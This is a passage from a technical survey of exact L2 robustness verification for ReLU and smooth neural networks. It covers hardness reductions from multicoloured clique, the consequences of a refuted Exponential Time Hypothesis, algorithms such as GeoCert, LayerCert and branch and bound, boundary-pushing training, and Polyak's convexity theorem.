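The right-hand side is 0.1 + 0.9 = 1 at (0, 1) and (−0.6, 0.8), but only 0.6 at (1, 0). The trick relies on having two dimensions, because in three dimensions many symmetric solids, such as the octahedron, are not zonotopes.

The network computes a weighted sum of these functions, one for each colour, with positive weights whose squares sum to 1. Over the unit ball in 2k dimensions, the sum reaches its maximum of 1 exactly at the inputs that encode a choice of one vertex per colour. At any other input of length 1, the sum is 1 − D²/2, where D is the distance to the nearest input that encodes a choice.

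For each pair of colours, another group of neurons encodes the edges of the graph. The group reads the four coordinates that belong to those colours and outputs 1 if the chosen vertices are not adjacent and 1 + δ if they are, for some small positive δ. Neurons with positive output weights can do this for any pattern of edges. The inputs that encode pairs of vertices all have the same length, so averaging |a·x| over every direction a gives the same value at each of them. No two of these inputs lie on the same line through the origin, and Das and colleagues show that one can therefore raise or lower each value slightly without changing the others. A linear program finds suitable weights in polynomial time because the dimension is fixed at four.

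The reduction multiplies the edge terms by a small number η, because they could otherwise shift the maximum to an input that encodes no choice. Moving a distance D away from an encoded choice loses D²/2 and gains at most ηΛD, where Λ bounds the slope of the edge terms, so the net gain is at most η²Λ²/2. A missing edge reduces the value by at least ηδ, which exceeds this gain if η is small enough. The maximum over the ball then exceeds a known threshold exactly when the graph has a multicoloured clique. If the threshold is the score of the right class, an exact verifier at radius 1 solves the clique problem, with d = 2k.

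Proving only W[1]-hardness would allow a much larger d. If every pair of colours had its own coordinates, d would be proportional to k², which is still a function of k. But a lower bound of n^k on the running time for clique would then give only about N^√d for verification. With d = 2k, the exponent is proportional to d, as it is for enumeration. Reducing the number of dimensions from quadratic to linear in k was the main difficulty, and Das and colleagues mention it as an example of the improvements they had to press language models for.

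### Why the L∞ box is easier here

The corresponding problem for the L∞ box is fixed-parameter tractable. Over an Lp ball of radius ε, the maximum of w_S·x is ε times the dual norm of w_S, so a verifier has to maximise the dual norm over the zonotope. The L1 and L∞ norms are dual to each other, and the L2 norm is its own dual. Das and colleagues prove W[1]-hardness for every rational p strictly between 1 and ∞. Their result does not cover p = 1 or p = ∞, the only cases in which the ball has corners.

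As with the L1 ball, a verifier only has to check the corners of the box, and the number of corners depends only on d. The table compares the distances for bias-free networks with positive output weights and x0 = 0.

| Perturbation | Norm to maximise over the zonotope | Complexity in d | Points or regions to check for n = 100, d = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | L∞ | polynomial time | 20 corners |
| L2 | L2 | W[1]-hard | about 3.8 trillion regions |
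| L∞ | L1 | fixed-parameter tractable | 1,024 corners |

In the plane, a disc has infinitely many extreme points, whereas a box has only four corners however many neurons the network has. Each point on the disc's edge uniquely maximizes some linear function over the disc, so two inputs can encode any number of graph vertices.

### Concurrent proofs

Other researchers proved the L2 result at about the same time. Das and colleagues describe a July 2026 proof by an agentic AI pipeline, in which language models work through a problem in many steps. That proof also reduces from multicoloured clique and uses 2k + 1 dimensions. Cao, Qi and Wang also used 2k + 1 dimensions, and their proof covers every rational p between 1 and ∞. Dewasurendra and Jayawardhana (2026), in *Convex Networks Remain Hard to Certify*, needed 11k + 1 dimensions, but their hard networks have whole-number weights and at most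 nine nonzero weights per neuron. Hardness in low dimension therefore does not depend on dense connections or finely tuned fractional weights. All four proofs place points on or near a circle.

Das and colleagues also used AI. In May 2026, two groups among them used fairly basic prompts to get first versions of their reductions from language models. They found gaps and flaws in the generated proofs and spent the following months repairing and simplifying them.

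### Approximation

The hardness result concerns exact answers. For networks with positive output weights and no biases, one can approximate r\* in time exponential only in d.

An approximate method evaluates f at finitely many unit vectors, chosen so that every direction is within an angle θ of one of them. If z is the longest vertex of the zonotope, some chosen vector x makes an angle of at most θ with z, so f(x) ≥ z·x ≥ ‖z‖·cos θ. The largest value found is therefore at least cos θ times the true maximum, and dividing it by cos θ gives a valid upper bound, hence a certified radius of at least r\*·cos θ. The number of directions needed does not depend on the number of neurons, but it grows quickly with the number of inputs. With two inputs, 100 evenly spaced directions are enough to certify more than 99.9% of r\*. With ten inputs, certifying 99% takes at least about 350 million.

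For a relative error of α, cos θ must be about 1 − α, so θ is about √(2α) and the number of directions is proportional to (1/α)^((d−1)/2) for fixed d. Cao and colleagues' deterministic algorithm has the same dependence on the error, and Froese and colleagues give a randomised algorithm.

This approach fails if output weights can have both signs, because the network's output may then be positive only in a very thin cone, which any fixed set of directions can miss. Froese and colleagues prove that, for a bias-free one-hidden-layer network, deciding whether the output is positive anywhere and approximating its maximum within any factor are both W[1]-hard in d. As in the previous section, r\* is finite for one answer and infinite for the other, so approximating r\* within any fixed factor is also W[1]-hard. The same holds for L1 and L∞ perturbations, since whether the network is positive anywhere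 does not depend on the norm.

Having few inputs helps even less when the network has more layers. A network with d inputs and ℓ − 1 hidden layers of n neurons each can have on the order of n^((ℓ−1)d) regions. Froese and colleagues show that deciding positivity is NP-hard even with a single input if the number of layers is unlimited. Each layer can fold the input line onto itself, so the number of linear pieces can grow exponentially with depth.

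### The refuted Exponential Time Hypothesis

Das, Froese and their co-authors also concluded that enumeration is essentially the best possible method, assuming the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Impagliazzo and Paturi proposed in 1999. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether n true-or-false variables can satisfy a list of clauses with up to three conditions each. It states that, for some constant c > 0, no algorithm solves 3-SAT in 2^(cn) time. This implies that clique cannot be solved in F(k)·n^(o(k)) time, where o(k) stands for any exponent that grows more slowly than k. Since d is proportional to k in their reductions, exact L2 verification cannot be done in F(d)·N^(o(d)) time either if the hypothesis holds.

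The hypothesis is false. OpenAI and Anthropic independently refuted it in October 2026, and NDTV's *AI May Have Disproved A 27-Year-Old Computer Science Theory* reports that both companies published versions of their proofs in Lean. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, give the running time of both algorithms as

2^(O(n·log log n / √log n)).

This exponent eventually falls below any fixed fraction of n, but only when n is enormous. Dias and Lima (2026), in *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation*, extracted the constants from OpenAI's proof. For formulas with a bounded number of clauses per variable, the proof guarantees no saving over trying all assignments at any size anyone could write down.

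The NP-hardness and W[1]-hardness results are unaffected, because the reductions are still correct and the conclusions require only P ≠ NP or FPT ≠ W[1]. The hypothesis implied FPT ≠ W[1], so its refutation removes one argument for that assumption but does not disprove it. The relevant reduction translates 3-SAT into clique, so a faster algorithm for 3-SAT does not automatically give one for clique. The refutation does imply, by equivalences that Molter recounts, that M[1], a class contained in W[1], equals FPT.

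The running-time bounds for verification, by contrast, are no longer supported. The same is true of a bound by Cao and colleagues, who used the hypothesis to rule out approximation algorithms whose running time depends on the error α only as (1/α)^(o(d)). This doesn't make verification any faster, but it leaves open the possibility of better algorithms. For example, W[1]-hardness is compatible with an algorithm that takes N^√d time, which for d = 100 would reduce the exponent from about 100 to 10.

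Other assumptions can replace the refuted one, such as the k×k Clique Hypothesis, which Szeider proposed on 30 October 2026. Under this hypothesis, no algorithm can decide in 2^(o(k log k)) time whether a graph whose vertices form a k by k grid has a clique with one vertex in each row. Molter reports that the hypothesis again rules out F(k)·n^(o(k)) time for clique, so combining it with Das and colleagues' reduction restores the original bound for L2 verification. However, the hypothesis is very new, and Szeider proposed it to preserve bounds of this kind.

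An older candidate is the Satisfiability Hypothesis, which Stearns and Hunt proposed in 1990. It states that no algorithm solves satisfiability for formulas of length L in 2^(L^(1−ε)) time, for any fixed ε > 0. The new algorithms are not fast enough to refute it, and Brunner and colleagues show that many lower bounds still hold under this hypothesis with slightly smaller exponents.

A similar argument works for verification. We split the s clauses of a 3-SAT formula into k groups, give each group a colour, and create one vertex for every way of satisfying a group. We join two vertices of different colours if they do not assign opposite values to any variable. The graph has at most k·2^(3s/k) vertices, and its multicoloured cliques correspond to solutions of the formula. If k grows as a small power of s, Das and colleagues' reduction would let an exact L2 verifier that runs in at most 2^(d^c)·N^√d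 time, for some constant c, solve satisfiability fast enough to refute the Satisfiability Hypothesis.

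## A ReLU network with few neuron boundaries in the ball

In the graph and clique networks, every neuron boundary passes through x0, so even a tiny L2 ball around x0 intersects all the linear regions. In a network with biases, the boundaries usually lie at various distances from x0. If only a few of them intersect the ball, exact verification is easy regardless of how many neurons and inputs the network has.

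### The distance to the nearest boundary

Neuron i switches on or off at the hyperplane w_i·x + b_i = 0. By the same argument as for a linear classifier, the distance from x0 to this hyperplane is

|w_i·x0 + b_i| / ‖w_i‖.

Let d_B be the smallest of these distances. If ε is at most d_B, no neuron switches inside the ball, so g is linear there. Its maximum is g(x0) + εν, where ν is the length of the gradient of g at x0. This formula reaches zero when ε equals d_D = |g(x0)|/ν. If there are several wrong classes, d_D is the smallest of their values.

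Croce, Andriushchenko and Hein (2018), in *Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions*, proved that comparing the two distances gives either the exact critical radius or a certificate:

- If d_D ≤ d_B, then r\* = d_D.
- If d_D > d_B, then r\* is at least d_B.

The theorem also covers deeper networks. Within one linear region, the input z to any neuron is a linear function of x, so the distance to that neuron's boundary is |z| divided by the length of the gradient of z.

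For ordinary networks, d_B is tiny. In *Towards Robust, Locally Linear Deep Networks*, Lee, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2019) measured it for a four-layer network that classified the handwritten digits in the MNIST dataset with 98% accuracy. The median over the test images was about 0.0006, while verification studies on MNIST often use radii around 0.3. Croce and colleagues trained a network with one hidden layer of 1,024 neurons on MNIST with standard training, and d_D ≤ d_B held for only 0.02% of test images. So a verifier usually has to check regions beyond the first.

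### A two-neuron example

Let x0 = 0 and

g(x) = max(0, x1 + 0.2) + 4·max(0, x2 − 0.6) − 1.

The boundaries are the lines x1 = −0.2 and x2 = 0.6, at distances 0.2 and 0.6 from x0. Only the first neuron is active at x0, so near x0 g equals x1 − 0.8, which reaches zero at distance 0.8. The theorem certifies a radius of only 0.2, because d_B = 0.2 is smaller than d_D = 0.8.

The point (0.8, 0) is an adversarial example, but not the nearest one. The table gives the nearest point with g = 0 in each of the four regions.

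| Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | g in this region | Nearest point with g = 0 | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| on | off | x1 − 0.8 | (0.8, 0) | 0.8 |
| on | on | x1 + 4x2 − 3.2 | (0.188, 0.753) | 3.2/√17 ≈ 0.776 |
| off | on | 4x2 − 3.4 | (−0.2, 0.85) | 0.873 |
| off | off | −1 | none | – |

So r\* is about 0.776. A verifier that used only the linear formula at x0 would wrongly declare the network robust at radius 0.79. The error can be much larger. If the second neuron's weight were 400 instead of 4, r\* would fall to about 0.602, while the formula at x0 would still give 0.8.

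### Exponential only in the number of boundaries that cut the ball

Let k be the number of neurons whose boundary lies closer to x0 than ε. These k neurons have at most 2^k combinations of on and off. Every other neuron stays on or stays off throughout the ball, so it contributes a linear function to g. For each combination, a convex quadratic program with at most k + 1 linear constraints finds the point nearest to x0 where g ≥ 0. With k = 10, there are at most 1,024 programs, regardless of the network's size.

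Exact L2 verification is therefore fixed-parameter tractable in k, although it is W[1]-hard in the number of inputs. If k grows no faster than the logarithm of the network's size, the total time is polynomial. Unless P = NP, no algorithm can run in time polynomial in both k and the network's size, because in a graph network k is the number of neurons.

The ball often meets fewer than 2^k regions. In the example, the two boundaries cross at (−0.2, 0.6), which is 0.632 from x0. A ball of radius 0.62 contains parts of both boundaries but not their crossing, so it meets only three regions. Having few inputs limits the number of regions further, as in the previous section.

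A verifier also only needs to enumerate the neurons with positive output weights in g. A neuron with a negative output weight adds a concave term to g, which a convex program can handle with one extra variable, as in the easy direction of the graph network. If p of the k neurons have positive output weights, 2^p convex programs are enough.

### GeoCert and mixed-integer programming

To find r\* itself, a verifier does not know in advance how large a ball to examine. *Provable Certificates for Adversarial Examples* introduced GeoCert, an algorithm that searches the regions outward from x0:

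1. Take the region that contains x0. Compute the distance from x0 to each of its faces and to the part of the decision boundary (where g = 0) inside it, and put all of these in a queue.
2. Remove the nearest item from the queue. If it is a piece of the decision boundary, stop, because its distance is r\*.
3. Otherwise the item is a face. Cross it into the next region, add that region's faces and decision boundary to the queue, and repeat step 2.

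In the two-neuron example, the queue starts with faces at 0.2 and 0.6 and a piece of decision boundary at 0.8. Crossing the face at 0.2 leads to the region where both neurons are off, which adds a face at 0.632. Crossing the face at 0.6 adds another face at 0.632 and a piece of decision boundary at 0.776. Both faces at 0.632 lead to the last region, whose decision boundary is at 0.873. The nearest item left in the queue is then the piece of decision boundary at 0.776, so the search ends.

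GeoCert removes items from nearest to farthest, so the latest distance is always a valid certified radius, even if a user stops the search early. GeoCert can also use a bound on how fast g changes (a Lipschitz constant), because a face on which g is far below 0 must be far from the decision boundary. The search then starts from a nontrivial certified radius and opens fewer regions.

The main exact alternative for L2 at the time was mixed-integer programming. It represents the network with linear constraints and a variable for each neuron that must be 0 (off) or 1 (on). A general-purpose solver then searches over these variables. The search is harder under L2 than under L∞ because the L2 distance is quadratic.

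The GeoCert paper compared GeoCert with mixed-integer programming on 128 MNIST images and two small networks that only distinguish ones from sevens. Both methods found the exact L2 radius, which averaged about 1.6. On a network with 70 hidden neurons, GeoCert took 4.8 seconds on average and mixed-integer programming took 4.0. On a network with two layers of 20 neurons, GeoCert took 21.9 seconds and mixed-integer programming took 5.8. A fast relaxation called Fast-Lip took about a hundredth of a second and certified a little over 80% of the exact radius.

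With three layers of 20 neurons, neither exact method finished within five minutes. By then, GeoCert had certified a larger radius in every example, such as 2.25 against the mixed-integer solver's 2.0. This comparison favours GeoCert somewhat, because the solver only tested the radii 0.5, 1, 2, 4 and so on, and could not have certified any radius between them.

### LayerCert

GeoCert treats the regions of a deep network as an unstructured collection, whereas LayerCert, an algorithm by Lim and colleagues, uses their layered structure. The first layer's boundaries are hyperplanes that cut the input space into large regions. Within each of these, the second layer's boundaries are also flat and cut it into smaller regions, and so on. LayerCert searches the large regions in order of distance and subdivides one only when it becomes the nearest item in the queue.

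This makes the quadratic programs smaller, because a program for a first-layer region has no conditions from later layers. It also reduces their number, because the work done for a large region is reused for the many small regions inside it. Lim and colleagues proved that each program LayerCert solves can be paired with a distinct program that GeoCert solves, and that LayerCert's program has the same conditions or a subset of them.

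Their L2 experiments used 100 images of ones and sevens and twelve networks with two to five hidden layers of 10 to 50 neurons, and searched up to radius 3. On the network with three layers of 50, GeoCert solved 234 quadratic programs per image on average and took 168 seconds. The best version of LayerCert, which also uses relaxations to discard regions, solved 87 and took 7 seconds. The number of programs is a fairer measure than the time, because the main solvers often failed on L2 problems and the experiments then used a much slower one.

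For a network with one hidden layer, the hierarchy has a single level, and LayerCert saves work only by computing the distance to each region once. In the two-neuron example, it would skip the second face at 0.632. When Lim and colleagues tested this change separately, it accounted for only a small part of the improvement.

### Projections without quadratic programs

Both algorithms spend most of their effort on quadratic programs, which find the distance to a face with all its edges. Fromherz and colleagues replaced this with the distance to the whole hyperplane that contains the face, which takes one dot product and a division. Graphics processors can compute many of these at once. The method decides robustness at a fixed radius ε as follows:

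1. Start with the region that contains x0.
2. In the current region, extend the decision boundary to a full hyperplane. If this is closer than ε, project x0 onto it and run the network on the projected point. If the answer changes, return "not robust". If not, return "unknown".
3. If the decision boundary is not that close, do the same distance check for every neuron boundary. For each one closer than ε, add the region on its other side to the queue, unless it has been there before.
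4. Move to the next region in the queue. If the queue is empty, return "robust".

The answer "robust" is reliable because a straight line from x0 to any adversarial example in the ball would cross only neuron boundaries closer than ε to x0, so the search would have reached the region that contains the example. The decision boundary in that region would also be closer than ε, and the method would have stopped with a different answer.

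Changing one sign in the two-neuron example shows how "unknown" arises. Let

g(x) = −max(0, x1 + 0.2) + 4·max(0, x2 − 0.6) − 1.

Where only the second neuron is on, the decision boundary is x2 = 0.85. The projection of x0 onto this line is (0, 0.85), but the first neuron is also on at that point, and g is −0.2 there. The nearest real adversarial example is (−0.2, 0.85), at distance 0.873. The network is therefore robust at radius 0.86 but not at 0.9, and the method returns "unknown" for both. Solving a quadratic program for that region would decide both cases, but the method would lose the speed it was designed for.

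Continuing the search after an inconclusive projection roughly halved the number of "unknown" answers, because it often finds a real adversarial example elsewhere. The method has a different weakness on networks with one hidden layer. The distance to each hyperplane is the same from every region, so unless the method stops early, it goes through all 2^k combinations, including those that do not occur in the ball.

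Fromherz and colleagues tested 100 images per network at radius 0.25, with a limit of two minutes per image. The table shows how many images each method settled as robust or not robust, with the median time in brackets.

| Dataset and hidden layers | Projections | GeoCert | Mixed-integer programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 3 layers of 20 | 95 (0.012 s) | 91 (11 s) | 67 (97 s) |
| MNIST, 6 layers of 20 | 88 (0.17 s) | 58 (79 s) | 0 |
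| MNIST, 9 layers of 20 | 60 (7.4 s) | 20 (over 120 s) | 0 |
| MNIST, 3 layers of 40 | 60 (6.7 s) | 27 (over 120 s) | 0 |
| Fashion-MNIST, 4 layers of 200 | 95 (0.025 s) | 59 (55 s) | 0 |
| Fashion-MNIST, 20 layers of 100 | 93 (0.057 s) | 50 (over 120 s) | 0 |

The number of neurons alone is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. Doubling the width of the three-layer MNIST network made the projection method more than 500 times slower, but the method verified a network with 2,000 neurons in a fraction of a second. The two Fashion-MNIST networks (which classify pictures of clothing) were trained in a way that pushes neuron boundaries away from the data, so few boundaries cut the ball.

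Mixed-integer programming did far worse here than in the GeoCert comparison, probably because the networks in that comparison only had to tell two digits apart. Croce and colleagues also found that, on larger networks with a limit of two minutes per image, the solver almost always ran out of time under L2, and they left it out of their L2 results.

### Branch and bound in 2026

More recent verifiers use branch and bound. They start with a relaxation that bounds g from above on the whole ball. If the bound is not below 0, they pick a neuron and split the problem into two parts, one with the neuron on and one with it off. They bound g on each part, discard any part where the bound is below 0, and split the rest. In the worst case they end up with all 2^k on/off combinations, but with a tight relaxation they discard most of them early.

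Until recently, the available relaxations were too loose under L2 for this to work well. In 2025, Chiu and colleagues published SDP-CROWN, a much tighter relaxation that handles networks with 65,000 neurons but does no splitting. In November 2026, Chiu and colleagues combined an improved version with branch and bound and allowed 150 seconds per image. They compared the share of images they could verify with the share that the network classified correctly even under attack. The difference is the share left undecided.

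On nine networks with small Lipschitz constants, the verifier left at most 2% of images undecided. On one of these, an MNIST network without convolutions tested at radius 1, it proved robustness for 49.5% of images and left 1% undecided, taking 8 seconds on average. β-CROWN, an older branch-and-bound verifier, proved robustness for 39% and took 49 seconds.

Five networks trained without this kind of regularisation were harder, with between 2% and 14.5% of images undecided. The worst case was a classifier for CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs, at a radius of about 0.125. The new method verified 49% of images, compared with 12.5% for β-CROWN. These convolutional networks are far larger than the ones GeoCert and LayerCert could handle.

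### Training that pushes boundaries away

Since d_B and d_D have simple formulas, training can increase them directly. Croce and colleagues add a penalty to the usual training objective for each training image:

max(0, 1 − d_B/γ_B) + max(0, 1 − d_D/γ_D).

Here γ_B and γ_D are target distances, and d_D is negative if the network misclassifies the image. The penalty is zero once both distances reach their targets. In practice it includes many of the nearest boundaries rather than only the closest, which speeds up training and enlarges the neighbouring regions.

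The effect on networks with one hidden layer of 1,024 neurons varied greatly between datasets. For German traffic signs, the share of test images where d_D ≤ d_B, so that the formula gives r\* exactly, rose from about 1% to over 99%, while the test error fell slightly, from 12.3% to 11.2%. The share rose from 0.4% to 11% on Fashion-MNIST, but only to 0.2% on MNIST. The MNIST share probably stayed low because the decision boundary lies farther from the images, so a linear region would have to be very large to reach it.

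Larger regions also help other verifiers. For the MNIST network at radius 0.3, a relaxation failed to certify 66% of test images after ordinary training and 9% after training with the penalty, while the ordinary test error rose from 1.7% to 2.4%. Penalising only d_D gave an average certified radius on MNIST of 0.35 instead of 0.69. Attacks needed equally large changes in both cases, so moving the neuron boundaries made the network easier to verify but not noticeably harder to attack.

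On CIFAR-10, this training raised a convolutional network's test error from 23% to 41%, or to 38% when Croce and colleagues also trained it on adversarial examples. Fromherz and colleagues saw a more extreme loss of accuracy with a related training method that discourages neurons from switching near the data. Their projection verifier settled all 100 CIFAR-10 images at radius 0.1, with a median time of 0.06 seconds, and found the network robust on 86 of them. But the network classified only 27 of those 86 correctly.

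Croce and Hein (2019), in *Provable robustness against all adversarial l_p-perturbations for p ≥ 1*, extended the penalty to several distances at once. They push boundaries away in the L1 and L∞ distances and obtain an L2 guarantee from the convexity of linear regions. If a linear region contains an L1 ball and an L∞ box around x0, it also contains every line segment between them. For an L1 radius of 1 and an L∞ radius of 0.1, the resulting shape contains an L2 ball of radius 0.316. In the 784 dimensions of an MNIST image, the union of the L1 ball and the box alone would contain an L2 ball of radius only about 0.105.

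Their MNIST network had a test error of 3.0%, compared with 0.9% after ordinary training. They could certify the correct answer for 79% of images against L1, L2 and L∞ changes alike, with an L2 radius of 0.3. They could certify none for the ordinary network. On CIFAR-10, with an L2 radius of 0.1, they certified 35% of images, and the test error rose from 23% to 47%.

Lee and colleagues also wanted larger linear regions, but because many explanations of a network's answer rely on its gradient, which can change abruptly at a neuron boundary. Their penalty treats the two parts of the fraction in the distance formula separately, keeping the gradient of each neuron's input z small and |z| at least 1. Computing the gradients for every neuron takes a lot of computation, so they estimate the penalty from a few randomly chosen input coordinates. Training then takes a little over twice as long as usual,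 and the method scales to an 18-layer network for photographs of 299 by 299 pixels.

On MNIST this raised the median distance to the nearest boundary from 0.0006 to 0.009 at the same accuracy, and to 0.03 with accuracy one percentage point lower. Even 0.03 is only a tenth of the radius of 0.3, so a verifier would still have to search many regions within that radius of a typical image.

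## A smooth network in a small ball

In a ReLU network, the gradient of g stays constant up to the nearest neuron boundary and then jumps. With smooth activations such as tanh, the gradient changes gradually. If the gradient is large at x0 and changes slowly, it keeps roughly the same direction throughout a small L2 ball around x0, so the maximum of g over that ball is easy to find, however many neurons and inputs the network has.

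Dvijotham and colleagues made this precise for networks with one hidden layer. As before, ν is the length of the gradient of g at x0. Let L be a curvature bound, meaning that

‖∇g(x) − ∇g(y)‖ ≤ L‖x − y‖ for all x and y.

If ε is below ν/(2L), a simple iteration converges to the global maximum of g over the ball. This bound is half of ν/L, the distance from x0 within which the gradient cannot reach zero.

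### The iteration

Each step computes the gradient at the current point x_k and jumps to the boundary of the ball in that direction, measured from x0:

x_{k+1} = x0 + ε·∇g(x_k)/‖∇g(x_k)‖.

Each step moves to the point on the ball where a linear function with this gradient is largest, so it solves the linear problem from the first section with updated weights. Projected gradient reduces to the same rule when its step size is very large.

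Let x\* be the true maximum. Each step multiplies the distance to x\* by at most

q = εL/(ν − εL),

which is below 1 exactly when ε is below ν/(2L). Starting from x0, the error after k steps is therefore at most εq^k. At half the threshold radius, q is 1/3, and about two steps gain a decimal digit of accuracy. At 99% of the threshold, q is 0.98 and a digit can take 115 steps.

An iteration like this approaches the maximum without reaching it, but finitely many steps are enough to determine whether the network is robust, unless the maximum is exactly 0. For any fixed q below 1, the number of steps grows only in proportion to the number of digits of accuracy required.

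### Computing ν and L from the weights

For a one-hidden-layer network, the gradient is

∇g(x) = Σ c_i h′(w_i·x + b_i) w_i.

At x0, its length is ν, which takes one forward and one backward pass through the network. (The theorem in the main text of the paper has two factors of this formula in the wrong order. The proof in the appendix has them right.)

To bound L, compare the gradients at two inputs x and y. The input to neuron i changes by w_i·(x − y), so h′ changes by at most γ|w_i·(x − y)|, where γ is the largest absolute value of the second derivative of h. For tanh, γ is 4/(3√3), or about 0.77, and for h(t) = t² it is 2. Let W be the matrix whose rows are the w_i, and let C be the diagonal matrix of the c_i. Then

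L = γ·σ(WᵀC)·σ(W),

where σ, the largest singular value, is the greatest factor by which a matrix can stretch a vector. Standard methods compute it with repeated matrix–vector products.

The threshold ν/(2L) gets smaller as the neurons get steeper. If we double every w_i and adjust the biases so that each neuron still receives the same input at x0, then ν doubles and L quadruples, so the threshold halves.

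### A tanh network

Let x0 = 0 and

g(x) = 2·tanh(x1) + tanh(x2) − 1.1.

The gradient at x0 is (2, 1), so ν = √5, or about 2.236. W is the identity matrix and the larger output weight is 2, so L is 2 × 0.77, or about 1.54. The threshold ν/(2L) is about 0.726.

At ε = 0.5, the iteration proceeds as follows.

| Step | Point | g |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0) | −1.100 |
| 1 | (0.447, 0.224) | −0.041 |
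| 2 | (0.433, 0.250) | −0.039 |
| 3 | (0.436, 0.246) | −0.039 |
| limit | (0.435, 0.246) | −0.039 |

The maximum of g is about −0.04, so the network is robust at radius 0.5. A verifier needs the error bound to prove this. Since q is 0.525, the error after six steps is at most 0.5 × 0.525⁶, or about 0.0105. Gradients in the ball have length at most ν + εL, or about 3.01. The true maximum is therefore at most 0.032 above the value at step 6, which is still below 0. In this example, each step actually reduces the error about sixfold, while the bound guarantees only about a twofold reduction.

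Repeating this for other radii gives r\* ≈ 0.521. A cruder method uses ν and L without iterating. A function with curvature bound L stays within Lε²/2 of its linear approximation, so the maximum of g lies between g(x0) + νε − Lε²/2 and g(x0) + νε + Lε²/2. In the example, the upper bound certifies radii up to 0.429 and the lower bound proves that an adversarial example exists for radii of 0.627 or more, while the iteration also decides the radii in between.

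The same two bounds show when the theorem can be used to find r\*. If |g(x0)| is at most 3ν²/(8L), g reaches zero at or before the threshold radius, and a binary search over ε finds r\* to any accuracy. In the example, |g(x0)| is 1.1, which is below this limit of about 1.22. If |g(x0)| is more than 5ν²/(8L), the crude bound already proves that the network is robust at every radius the theorem covers.

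### Why the iteration converges

The gradient changes by at most εL between x0 and any other point of the ball, so its length is at least ν − εL everywhere in the ball. Since ν − εL is positive, g has no maximum in the interior. At a maximum on the boundary, the gradient must point straight outwards, since otherwise a small move along the boundary would increase g. A jump from such a point leads back to the same point, so every maximum is a fixed point of the iteration.

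Now apply one step to two different points x and y of the ball. Their gradients differ by at most L‖x − y‖. The step rescales both gradients to length ε. We can do this in two stages:

1. Shorten both gradients to length ν − εL. This projects them onto a ball of that radius, and projection onto a ball never moves two points further apart.
2. Multiply both by ε/(ν − εL).

After the step, the two points are therefore at most q‖x − y‖ apart. If q is below 1, there cannot be two fixed points, because a step would bring them closer together, and fixed points do not move. A maximum always exists and is a fixed point, so it is the only one, and the iteration converges to it from any starting point in the ball.

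### Polyak's convexity theorem

Dvijotham and colleagues take this result from Boris Polyak's *Convexity of Nonlinear Image of a Small Ball with Applications to Optimization* (2001). The paper presents the iteration as an application of a more general theorem about smooth maps with several outputs.

Let F be such a map, for example the list of attack objectives for several wrong classes. Its derivative at x0 is a matrix whose rows are the gradients of the outputs. Let ν now be the smallest singular value of this matrix, and let L be a Lipschitz constant of the derivative. With a single output, these are the same ν and L as before. Polyak proved that if ε is below ν/(2L), the vectors F(x) for all x in the ball form a convex set.

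For the proof, let x and y be two points in the ball at distance ℓ from each other. We need a point in the ball where F is halfway between F(x) and F(y). Because F is curved, its value at the midpoint of x and y can differ from that halfway value by up to Lℓ²/8. The proof must show that a small move from the midpoint can correct this error without leaving the ball.

Because the ball is round, every point within ℓ²/(8ε) of the midpoint is still inside it. Throughout the ball, the smallest singular value of the derivative is at least ν − εL. A version of Newton's method then shows that moves of length up to ℓ²/(8ε) can correct any error up to (ν − εL)·ℓ²/(8ε). This is enough if

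Lℓ²/8 ≤ (ν − εL)·ℓ²/(8ε),

which simplifies to 2εL ≤ ν. Both the error and the available room are proportional to ℓ², so the condition does not depend on which two points we chose.

The L∞ box lacks this property. If two points lie on the same flat face, so does their midpoint, and no ball around that midpoint fits inside the box. Polyak remarked that the theorem does not extend to norms whose balls are not curved in this way. *On the Polyak convexity principle and its application to variational analysis* (2013) extends it to a class of other norms whose balls are round, and gives a counterexample for L∞.

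When g is the only output, the convexity theorem adds nothing, because the values of any continuous function on a ball of any radius form an interval, which is convex. The contraction argument proves the result without it. Convexity becomes useful when a question involves several outputs, such as how high the score of one wrong class can rise while another stays below the right one. Polyak showed that the duality theory of convex optimisation applies to such problems in small balls, although the functions are not convex. Ordinary robustness does not need this, because each wrong class is a separate maximisation problem. Treating the classes together would also shrink the permitted radius, since the joint ν is at most the length of the shortest individual gradient.

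For maps with several outputs, the constant 1/2 in the threshold is the best possible. Polyak's example has outputs x1x2 − x1 and x1x2 + x2, with ν = 1 and L = √2. The image of the ball is convex up to radius 1/(2√2), or about 0.354, and is not convex at slightly larger radii. For quadratic maps, *On Local Convexity of Quadratic Transformations* (2014) improves the theorem by replacing L with a smaller constant.

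### Two maxima beyond the threshold

A single attack objective can also fail to have a unique maximum once the ball is too large. Let x0 = 0 and

g(x) = x1 + x2².

A network with three squared neurons computes this function, because

x1 + x2² = ((x1 + 1)/2)² − ((x1 − 1)/2)² + x2².

The gradient at 0 is (1, 0), so ν = 1, and the weight formula gives L = 2. The theorem covers radii below 0.25. The first step of the iteration goes to (ε, 0). The gradient there is again (1, 0), so the iteration stops.

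Up to ε = 0.5, this point is the maximum. Above 0.5, which is ν/L, there are two maxima, both at x1 = 0.5, one on each side of the x1 axis. At ε = 1 they are (0.5, 0.866) and (0.5, −0.866), where g is 1.25, but the iteration returns (1, 0), where g is 1. The point (1, 0) isn't a local maximum, since g increases along the circle in both directions from it. If we subtract 1.1 from g, a verifier that relied on the iteration would report a maximum of −0.1 and wrongly declare the network robust. Because g is quadratic, trust-region methods can still find both maxima exactly.

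In this example the iteration happens to work up to twice the theorem's threshold. A small change removes this slack. Let

g(x) = x1 − x1² + x2².

Two squared neurons and a constant are enough for this function, since x1 − x1² = 1/4 − (x1 − 1/2)². Again ν = 1 and L = 2. On the circle of radius ε, x2² equals ε² − x1², so g equals x1 − 2x1² + ε². This is largest at x1 = 1/4 if the circle extends that far, so for every ε above 0.25 there are two maxima, one on either side of the x1 axis. For ε between 0.25 and 0.5, the iteration from 0 stops between them, at (ε, 0). At ε = 0.4, for example, it returns 0.24, while the maximum is 0.285. Above 0.5, the gradient at (ε, 0) points inwards, and the iteration alternates between (ε, 0) and (−ε, 0). So ν/(2L) is the largest threshold that any theorem based on ν and L alone can have, even for networks with one hidden layer.

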